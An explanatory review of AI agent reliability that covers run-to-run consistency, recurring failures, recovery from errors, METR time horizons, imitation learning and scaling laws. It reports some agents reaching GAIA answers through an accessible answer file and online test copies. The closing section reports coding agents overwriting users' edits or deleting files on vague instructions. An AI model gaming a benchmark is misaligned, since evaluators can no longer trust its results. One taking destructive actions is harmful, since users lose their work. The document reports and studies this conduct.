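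Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency on tasks closer to an agent's ordinary work. The final version of their study, presented at a 2026 conference, covers 15 models, up from 14 in the first version, and includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents tried 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The researchers left out 24 airline tasks in which earlier work had found mistakes. Each agent ran each task five times, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which kept their default settings.

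An agent's consistency score $C$ is the average of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is its success rate on a task. If the agent runs a task five times, that task scores 0.36 when four runs have the same result and 0.04 when only three do.

*New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the first version, reported scores between 30% and 75%. Readers then found that the original formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The old scores are therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. On the other 25% to 70% of tasks, depending on the model, the agent both succeeded and failed at least once.

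Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87 with the corrected formula. These are not directly comparable with the old scores, because the researchers also closed several routes by which agents could find the answers to GAIA tasks. These routes included a file containing the correct answer, in a folder the agent could open, and copies of the test published online, which some agents went straight to.

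The corrected scores let us estimate how much of the error was variance. Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1-4p(1-p)$, the average variance equals $(1-C)/4$. One agent on the tracker succeeds on 79.0% of runs and has a consistency score $C$ of 0.87. Its variance is 3.25% and its error is 21%, so variance makes up about 15% of the error. The same calculation for all 15 agents gives shares between 6% and 25%. Variance estimated from five runs is a fifth too low on average, and correcting for this raises the range to between about 8% and 31%.

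So most of these agents' error was systematic, which seems to conflict with the large variance shares that Hägele and colleagues found on hard tasks. This is partly because the two groups score errors differently. If an agent gives five different wrong answers to a question, Rabanser and colleagues count five identical failures and call it perfectly consistent, while Hägele and colleagues would count the answers mostly as variance. Pass-or-fail scoring suits anyone who only needs to know whether a second run would succeed. Hägele and colleagues' method is better for predicting whether failures will look alike, which matters to someone designing a check. Rabanser and colleagues also removed one source of variation by using temperature zero, and they warn that their results may overestimate consistency at higher settings.

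They also found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. They attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs differ more. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order.

The formula may account for some of this. A model that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency. If training then teaches it to succeed half the time, its score falls to 0, although it has improved. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of runs and scores 0.80, while one that succeeds on 66.5% scores 0.69. Consistency can therefore fall as a model moves from always failing to always succeeding. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from that point.

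Princeton University reports that the newest models in the final version continued the earlier trend, with all of them noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but their overall reliability improving much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The overall reliability score combines consistency, the effects of rewording and tool failures, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results, so it does not show that run-to-run variation stayed the same.

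### Failures that recur

A larger collection of runs also points to systematic error. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a test in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. The tasks used real applications such as calendars, online shops and databases, and took about 20 rounds of tool calls on average.

| Result over three runs | Pairs of model and task | Share of pairs | Failed runs |
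|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 286 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Two successes | 248 | 10.8% | 248 |
| One success | 267 | 11.7% | 534 |
| No success | 1,485 | 65.0% | 4,455 |

About 85% of the failed runs came from model-task pairs with no successful runs. Three runs are too few to show that the model cannot do those tasks, because an agent that succeeds 20% of the time still has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. Variance makes up about 10% of total error after adjusting for the small number of runs.

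The proportion of error that comes from chance depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are for the agent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%. It had mixed results on about 42% of tasks and failed every time on 22%. This agent had much more to gain from consistency than most of the models on Toolathlon.

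*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long office jobs that usually involved two or more business applications. For four of the models, the best score out of three attempts was about 8 percentage points higher than the score on one attempt. The top model in the main test, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 43.9% with credit for partly finished work. Repeated attempts therefore helped, but they did not recover most of the missing points. Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores to the complexity of the tasks rather than to random variation.

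Different models can share a systematic error. One of those jobs required the agent to register a company as a customer in an accounting program. The instructions also named the company's contact, and entering that person's name in the form could create a record for an individual instead. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all created the wrong kind of record, so a vote among the three would not have corrected the mistake.

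An error that appears on only some runs may still have a fixed cause. Toloka's *Agents don’t have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* looked at tasks that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed. On about 74% of them, all the failing runs had missed the same field in the same way. Chance determined only whether the agent made that error on a given run, so a developer could look for the error and train against it, as with any other systematic error. Toloka sells training data, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also reports that newer models fixed many of the occasional failures but still failed to solve 93% to 99% of the tasks that an older model always failed.

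### Unclear instructions and unstable plans

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single measure of variance hides failures with different causes and remedies. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. An OSWorld task may allow several reasonable interpretations, while the program that marks it accepts only one, so they first rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, without explaining how to achieve it.

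The researchers also gave the agent feedback after it failed. In one version, the agent could make up to five further attempts but was told only that it had failed. In another, a model playing the user explained how the result differed from what the user wanted. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed on all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
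| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed on every run by 12 percentage points. Its average success rate rose almost as much, from 57.6% to 68.1%. Clarification therefore corrected misunderstandings that had occurred on every run as well as those that had occurred on only some runs. For GPT-5 and Claude, it worked slightly better than up to five blind retries.

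These gains are probably larger than a company could expect. The researchers took the clarifications from the marking program, and the simulated user had access to the same information. A real customer knows what they want but may not realise which detail is missing. Retries also work only for mistakes that can be corrected.

Even after clarification, agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. GPT-5 succeeded on 68.1% of runs, but it succeeded on all three runs for only 57.6% of tasks. The researchers suspected that the agents chose different plans on different runs and that some plans were more fragile than others. They had already tried having the three small open models write a plan in advance and reuse it on every run with no randomness. Compared with ordinary sampling, this helped OpenCUA, made little difference to UI-TARS and did not improve Qwen3-VL. A plan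 written before the agent has tried the task may be poor, and reusing it repeats its faults.

Plans based on experience did better. A program compared several runs of the same task, noted what worked and what failed, and wrote a plan for the next three runs. It then revised the plan using the results.

| Plan | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
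| From earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved at each stage, and Kimi gained from the first plan. Claude got worse, then recovered most of the loss. The researchers think Claude received incomplete plans because it tended to solve tasks by writing code, which made its work harder for the comparison program to analyze. They also told the program which earlier runs had succeeded. To do the same for its own agent, a company would need a reliable way to check the results.

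### How runs drift apart

Lee looked for the point at which successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task diverge. For each task, he identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs used. He measured how closely each run's tools matched this set by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. When he scored a model's runs, he left runs by models from the same family out of the set, so that no model was compared with its own runs.

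Successful runs matched the usual tools slightly better than failed ones, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A clear difference appeared only after about three quarters of the run and was largest at the end. An unusual tool call also made the next one about 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Lee concludes that random choices gradually push an agent away from a workable solution, and that no single early mistake decides the result.

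The timing could also mean that failure leads to drift, since an agent may turn to unusual tools because its search has found nothing. Lee acknowledges that something he did not measure could cause both the drift and the failure. His analysis also treats sampling as the only difference between runs, although server load and small changes in an application can affect runs too.

If drift does cause failure, a program could watch for it. Lee estimates that restarting a third of runs three quarters of the way through, choosing those whose tools least match the usual ones, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. He calculated this from finished runs without restarting any, and only for tasks on which a model had both succeeded and failed. He proposes testing the estimate by copying a run at that point, letting one copy continue and restarting the other. Restarting, like retrying, works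 only if nothing the run has done so far is permanent.

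## Whether errors multiply or get corrected over long tasks

How well LeCun's formula, $(1-e)^n$, describes real agents depends on its three assumptions: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery.

### An agent that can return to the right path

The alternative that Miranda proposes has two states. An agent on the right path leaves it with probability $e$ at each step, and an agent off the path returns with probability $r$. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent is off the path. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so

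$$(1-q)\,e = q\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 20%, $q$ is about 5% whether the task has 100 steps or a million. Without recovery, the agent is almost certain to have failed by step 1,000.

The value of $q$ depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the chance of recovery through training would lower it to 2.4%, as would halving the error rate. At the original rates, the agent still leaves the path nine or ten times in 1,000 steps and spends about five steps off it each time. To return, it must also repair any damage, which may be impossible after a payment to the wrong customer.

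Suppose the agent also has a 2% chance of taking an irreversible action at each step off the right path. The table shows the chance that it is on the right path after a given number of steps.

| Steps | No recovery | 20% recovery | 20% recovery, 2% risk of irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 40% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0% | 95% | 0.02% |

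A ruined run cannot be recovered, so the chance of success still shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. LeCun's formula applies again, with an error rate of about 0.09% per step instead of 1%. Recovering from other errors lets the agent work about eleven times longer at the same risk, but the risk still grows with the length of the task. Requiring approval for payments would reduce the 2%, which makes a bigger difference in longer tasks.

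Examples of models correcting themselves are easy to find. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave a Llama 3 model a sentence that began by calling Mark Zuckerberg the head of Apple. The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook, but on other attempts it carried on with the false statement. A single example like this shows that $r$ is above zero, but not how large it is.

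Recovery should be easier when something outside the model signals the mistake, such as a tool's error message. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison may be between models with and without a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects their work. Recovery also takes time and money. To score agents whose tools fail, *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) divides their success rate by a factor that grows with the cost of the run. An agent that finishes 90% of its runs at half the maximum cost would score 0.72.

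### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant as a very simple task gets longer. Models were given a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The list contained all the knowledge the model needed, and the words determined each step, so any failure was one of execution, meaning a failure to carry out a known plan.

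All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which does not fit a nearly perfect first step. The researchers confirmed that accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Changing the temperature did not alter the trends, so random token choice is unlikely to explain the decline.

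As a run goes on, the text the model has to read gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with an entirely correct record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers in the record. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to contain more. Larger models kept going for more turns but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

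The error rate was not constant and the errors were not independent, and both made long runs worse than the error rate on the first step would suggest. However, models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. They could also do many more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100 before half of their runs contained a mistake. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 3,000 steps.

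These results don't show whether models can recover from mistakes, because Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed from its first mistake. Adding numbers is also far simpler than most work people give to agents.

### Whether agents have a half-life

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has timed skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

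Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of LeCun's formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon, which Ord compares to the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, or 25%. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not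 very good at recovering from mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. About half of them succeeded at tasks lasting an hour and a half. From that, the formula predicts that 6% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting themselves. He also warned that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern.

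In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the claim of a constant failure rate, relying on a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, $k$, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if it falls as a task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so an agent that had got through the start of a task without failing seemed less likely to fail later.

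Mixing easy and hard tasks can create the same appearance. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 11 hours | 47% | 0.05% | 23% |

Lengthening tasks from zero to one hour reduces the number of successes by 28%, while lengthening them from 10 hours to 11 reduces it by only 7%. The hourly failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from easy tasks.

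Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the usual kinds can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures them. He looks at repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed twice on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of risk. If most of the risk comes early, the agent faces it twice in two short runs, so it is less likely to succeed in both than in one long run. If the risk builds up towards the end, the agent is more likely to succeed in both short runs than in the long one.

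Zhao's estimates suggest that, for the strongest models, the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. In METR's newer data set, two successes on a task were typically as likely as one success on a task about 1.4 times as long. If the failure rate were constant, the second task would be twice as long. No model's results showed a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older data set, his analysis rejected both a constant and a falling rate. The evidence for a rising rate is less certain in the newer data, where it disappeared when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

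He gives two possible explanations. The failure rate may really rise within a task, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, or the difficulty of tasks may grow faster than the time they take a person. METR's data cannot separate these explanations because each task has only one length. All of his results also assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, an assumption he could not check.

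There is good evidence that the time a task takes a human is only a loose measure of its difficulty for an agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an agent than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

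Tasks of similar length also differ greatly in how reliably a model completes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. A half-life therefore describes a collection of tasks fairly well but poorly predicts whether an agent will finish any particular one.

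### How long a task agents can complete

The horizons METR measures have become too long for its original tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 piece by Cotra, who works at METR, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the collection has few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long those take a person. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. At 80% success, that model's horizon was 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a 2026 essay. The essay also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that put the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours.

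The human completion times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if these times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times usually differ, the time horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes models as getting harder to measure. The assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

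METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. A longer horizon at lower success rates does not show how long the 99% horizon is, because the two curves Ord considered give very different answers. The table applies both curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ |
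|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | Under 1 second |

Ord notes that the Weibull curve, which has the same number of parameters as METR's curve, puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and that the data do not show which is right. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 can therefore learn very little from the 50% horizon.

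Agents do much worse on everyday work at AI companies than their results on METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The essay's extrapolation from METR's data gives task lengths more than 30 times as long for both companies.

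OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates success rates for October 2026 at 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If agents failed at a constant rate over time, doubling the task length would reduce 46% to about 21%. Success varied more by the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A mixture of easy and hard work would explain why success declined slowly with length, and may explain the same pattern in METR's data.

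METR's time horizons are probably too optimistic for irreversible actions. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which includes the fact that very few of the tasks are "punishing". An agent that breaks a program during a test can usually repair it before anyone scores the result. A horizon of several hours on such tasks does not mean an agent could handle payments for several hours with the same chance of success.

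### What demonstrations leave out

Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends partly on the kind of data it learned from. An expert's demonstrations rarely show the situations that a learner's own mistakes create, so when a machine is trained to copy the expert, one mistake makes another more likely. Researchers in imitation learning found this in work on robots and games before language models were common.

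*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a model learns from demonstrations, its expected number of errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner errs with probability $e$ at each step when it is in situations familiar from the demonstrations. In the worst case, every step after its first error is also wrong. A first error at step 1 of an $n$-step task then makes $n$ steps wrong, a first error at step 2 makes $n-1$ wrong, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}n^2e$. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 100-step task has about 5 wrong steps on average, and a 200-step task has about 19. If the learner recovered after each mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

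With Geoffrey Gordon, they proposed a remedy the next year in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their method, called DAgger, trains a learner on demonstrations and then lets it act. The expert looks at the situations that the learner got into, including those caused by its mistakes, and marks what the right action would have been. The learner trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The number of wrong steps then grows at most in proportion to

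$$u\,n\,e$$

where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the later cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can quickly put things right, $u$ is small and the total grows in line with length. When one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $n$, which brings back the square. Better data teaches a learner how to return to the path, but only where a way back exists.

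In a test on the racing game Super Tux Kart, a learner trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which adds training data about the learner's own mistakes, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training.

A later result is more favorable to ordinary demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied learners trained with the loss used for language models, which depends on the probability the learner gave to each demonstrated action. The paper proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate need not grow with the length of the task, because longer demonstrations contain more examples. A thousand demonstrations of 100 steps provide 100,000 examples, while a thousand of 1,000 steps provide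 a million. If ten times as many examples cut the error rate per step to a tenth, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task stays about the same.

This works only if the same rule applies throughout the task, so that practice at one step helps with the others. The learner must also be able to represent what the expert does, and the total penalty for failure must not grow with the task's length, as when a task is graded only pass or fail. Looking up an order before refunding it fits these conditions well, but a research project that keeps raising new kinds of problem does not, because practice at one later step helps little with the others. Foster and colleagues found that when the conditions hold, learning from the learner's own mistakes has no general advantage over copying the expert, although it can still help on particular tasks.

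A learner that imitates an expert can match some actions exactly, such as choosing a tool, but it is nearly always slightly off when actions are continuous, such as the force a robot applies. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert acts smoothly and the physical system settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof covers any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a simple, smooth rule for acting. More complicated rules, such as committing to several actions at once, can avoid this growth, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

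Most software agents choose among discrete commands, so the result of Foster and colleagues applies more closely to them. But self-conditioning resembles the problem that Ross and Bagnell described, since the models did worse when given records full of errors. Reasoning models did not have this weakness, and they usually learn by reinforcement from their own attempts. That fits the theory, but Sinha and colleagues compared finished models, so the written reasoning may explain the difference instead.

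### A proof of 17.4 million lines

Mathematics has produced the longest chains of correct steps. *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The version written for the proof checker Lean was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000.

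A model would need an error rate of at most about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of writing 17.4 million correct lines without corrections. Even the short version would require about one in 110,000. Nothing suggests that models are that accurate, but they don't have to be, because Lean rejects a step that does not follow and the model can try another. A failed attempt only takes time. In the two-state model, $r$ is high and the risk of an irreversible action is zero. A model that got half of its lines wrong could still finish the short version in about 152,000 attempts at individual lines, if it eventually found a correct version of each one.

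The proof is therefore strong evidence against the claim that small errors must ruin a long task. The finished file does not record the failed attempts, so it is no evidence that the model rarely errs. The proof's original length also exaggerates the achievement, since more than 99% of the lines turned out to be unnecessary.

Few agents get such reliable feedback. If a customer has two orders and a support agent refunds the wrong one, the payment system sends the same confirmation as it would for the right one, so nothing prompts the agent to correct the mistake.

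## How far more data and training have lowered error rates

An agent cannot correct a mistake that nothing signals, so its owner has to rely on training to make mistakes rare. Training on more text of the same sort improves a model's predictions slowly and at a fairly regular rate. Training in situations where agents often fail can change their actions much faster, but it sometimes doesn't fix closely related failures.

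### What ten times the data achieves

Developers judge pretraining by a model's loss. At each point in a text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values over the whole text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

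A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The best-known one dates from 2022, when the developers of a model called Chinchilla fitted it to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The model-size term $A/N^{\alpha}$ shrinks as the model grows, and the data term $B/D^{\beta}$ shrinks as the training data grows. $E$ is the irreducible error, which neither a larger model nor more data reduces.

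Chinchilla's developers estimated $\beta$ at 0.28. Ten times as much data therefore divides the data term by $10^{0.28}$, or about 1.9. Cutting the term tenfold takes $10^{1/0.28}$, or about 3,700, times as much data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 for the irreducible error, 0.09 for model size and only 0.14 for data. Ten times the data would have lowered the total by less than 4%.

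Later researchers revised these numbers. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had caused much of the mismatch, and the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. With their corrected exponent of 0.37, a tenfold cut takes about 540 times the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports almost the same exponent when all the runs are fitted together, but a wide range of exponents when each model size is fitted separately.

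| Training runs | Irreducible error | Data exponent | Extra data for a tenfold cut in the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 1.69 | 0.28 | 3,700 times |
| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.37 | 540 times |
| Chinchilla, each model size fitted separately | Varies | Mostly 0.3 to 0.6 | 46 to 2,200 times |
| Models trained on computer code | 0.22 | 0.30 | 2,300 times |

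The last row comes from *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), which used 117 training runs. A rival formula fitted the same runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and put the irreducible error at zero. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) takes the more usual view that some loss would remain even with infinite data and an infinitely large model. Existing runs can't settle this, because they are all far from that limit, and formulas that fit them similarly well can give different values for the loss there.

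Researchers have not settled on the shape of the formula either. *Skaling* (2026) presents an amended version. On one large set of runs, it predicted the results of training on more data with less than half the error of the Chinchilla formula. Majumdar derives a version in which only the larger of the model-size and data terms counts, so a model too small for its data gains nothing from more data. The Chinchilla formula always predicts at least a small gain.

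### Why irreducible loss is not a floor on wrong actions

Most irreducible loss reflects the many valid ways to continue a text. Suppose the support agent could open its reply in eight equally good and equally likely ways. A perfect predictor would give each opening a probability of one in eight, so its loss at that point would be about 2.08 nats, even though none of the eight would be a mistake. Later in the same output, only one tool may be correct under the policy, and the loss on the token that names it can be close to zero.

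The amount of unavoidable uncertainty also depends on the kind of text and how much preceding text the model is given. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four open models predicted different kinds of writing. Poems were much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles. On web pages, predictions kept improving as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. With more preceding text, the models also predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty, while other tokens remained uncertain. Scheibner and colleagues caution that the differences between kinds of text may partly reflect the models' training data.

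Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide the improvement that an agent's owner cares about. Suppose the agent writes 200 tokens per request, and one of them decides whether it looks up the order or pays the refund at once. If training cuts the chance of the wrong choice from 1% to 0.1%, the loss on that token falls from 0.010 to 0.001. This lowers the average over 200 tokens by less than 0.00005, which is too small to notice when the average is near 2. The average could also fall because the model predicts polite phrases better, with no change in how it handles refunds. Researchers therefore have to count wrong actions to find out whether agents take fewer of them.

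### Destructive actions in successive models

OpenAI has used further training to make coding agents less likely to destroy a user's work. An agent may undo edits that a user makes to a file while the agent is still working on the project. It may also respond to a vague instruction, such as "clean the folder", by running a command that permanently deletes files.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a November 2025 report on the model's safety tests, describes training against this failure. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it left those edits alone. Like the DAgger method in imitation learning, this gave the agent practice in situations that arise during its own work. OpenAI then tested how well models preserved users' changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5-Codex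 scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had received the new training, scored 0.75.

OpenAI continued the series in its GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 and added a harder test, in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without altering the user's.

| Score | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
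| Undoing its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Keeping the user's work while undoing | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

From GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5, the shortfall on the original test fell from 0.34 to 0.10, but training was not the only cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same reinforcement learning with conflicting edits, along with new instructions in the surrounding program that told the model to resolve such conflicts with the user. The largest gain in the series, from a score of 0.76 to 0.88, may therefore be partly due to the instructions.

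In July 2026, OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 models to preserve users' changes without the extra cautious instructions that earlier models had received. The largest version, Sol, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same set of tests. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. So training can achieve much of what the instructions did, but a score for GPT-5.5 without the instructions would make the comparison more informative.

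An agent can also avoid destroying anything by doing very little. When OpenAI gave credit only for finishing the task correctly without overwriting the user's work, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44. Most of the remaining failures on these deliberately difficult tasks therefore came from not getting the work done, although a company might reasonably prefer an unfinished task to a lost file.

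Training an agent to avoid one kind of error may not protect it from others. GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions in general, but worse on a harder test that required it to undo its own work while sparing the user's. OpenAI then trained agents specifically to do this with simulated user work, and GPT-5.5 got it exactly right about half the time, up from 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is only one pair of skills, but both involve telling the agent's work from the user's. If improvement doesn't carry over between skills this similar, developers should not assume that it will extend to failures nobody has thought of.

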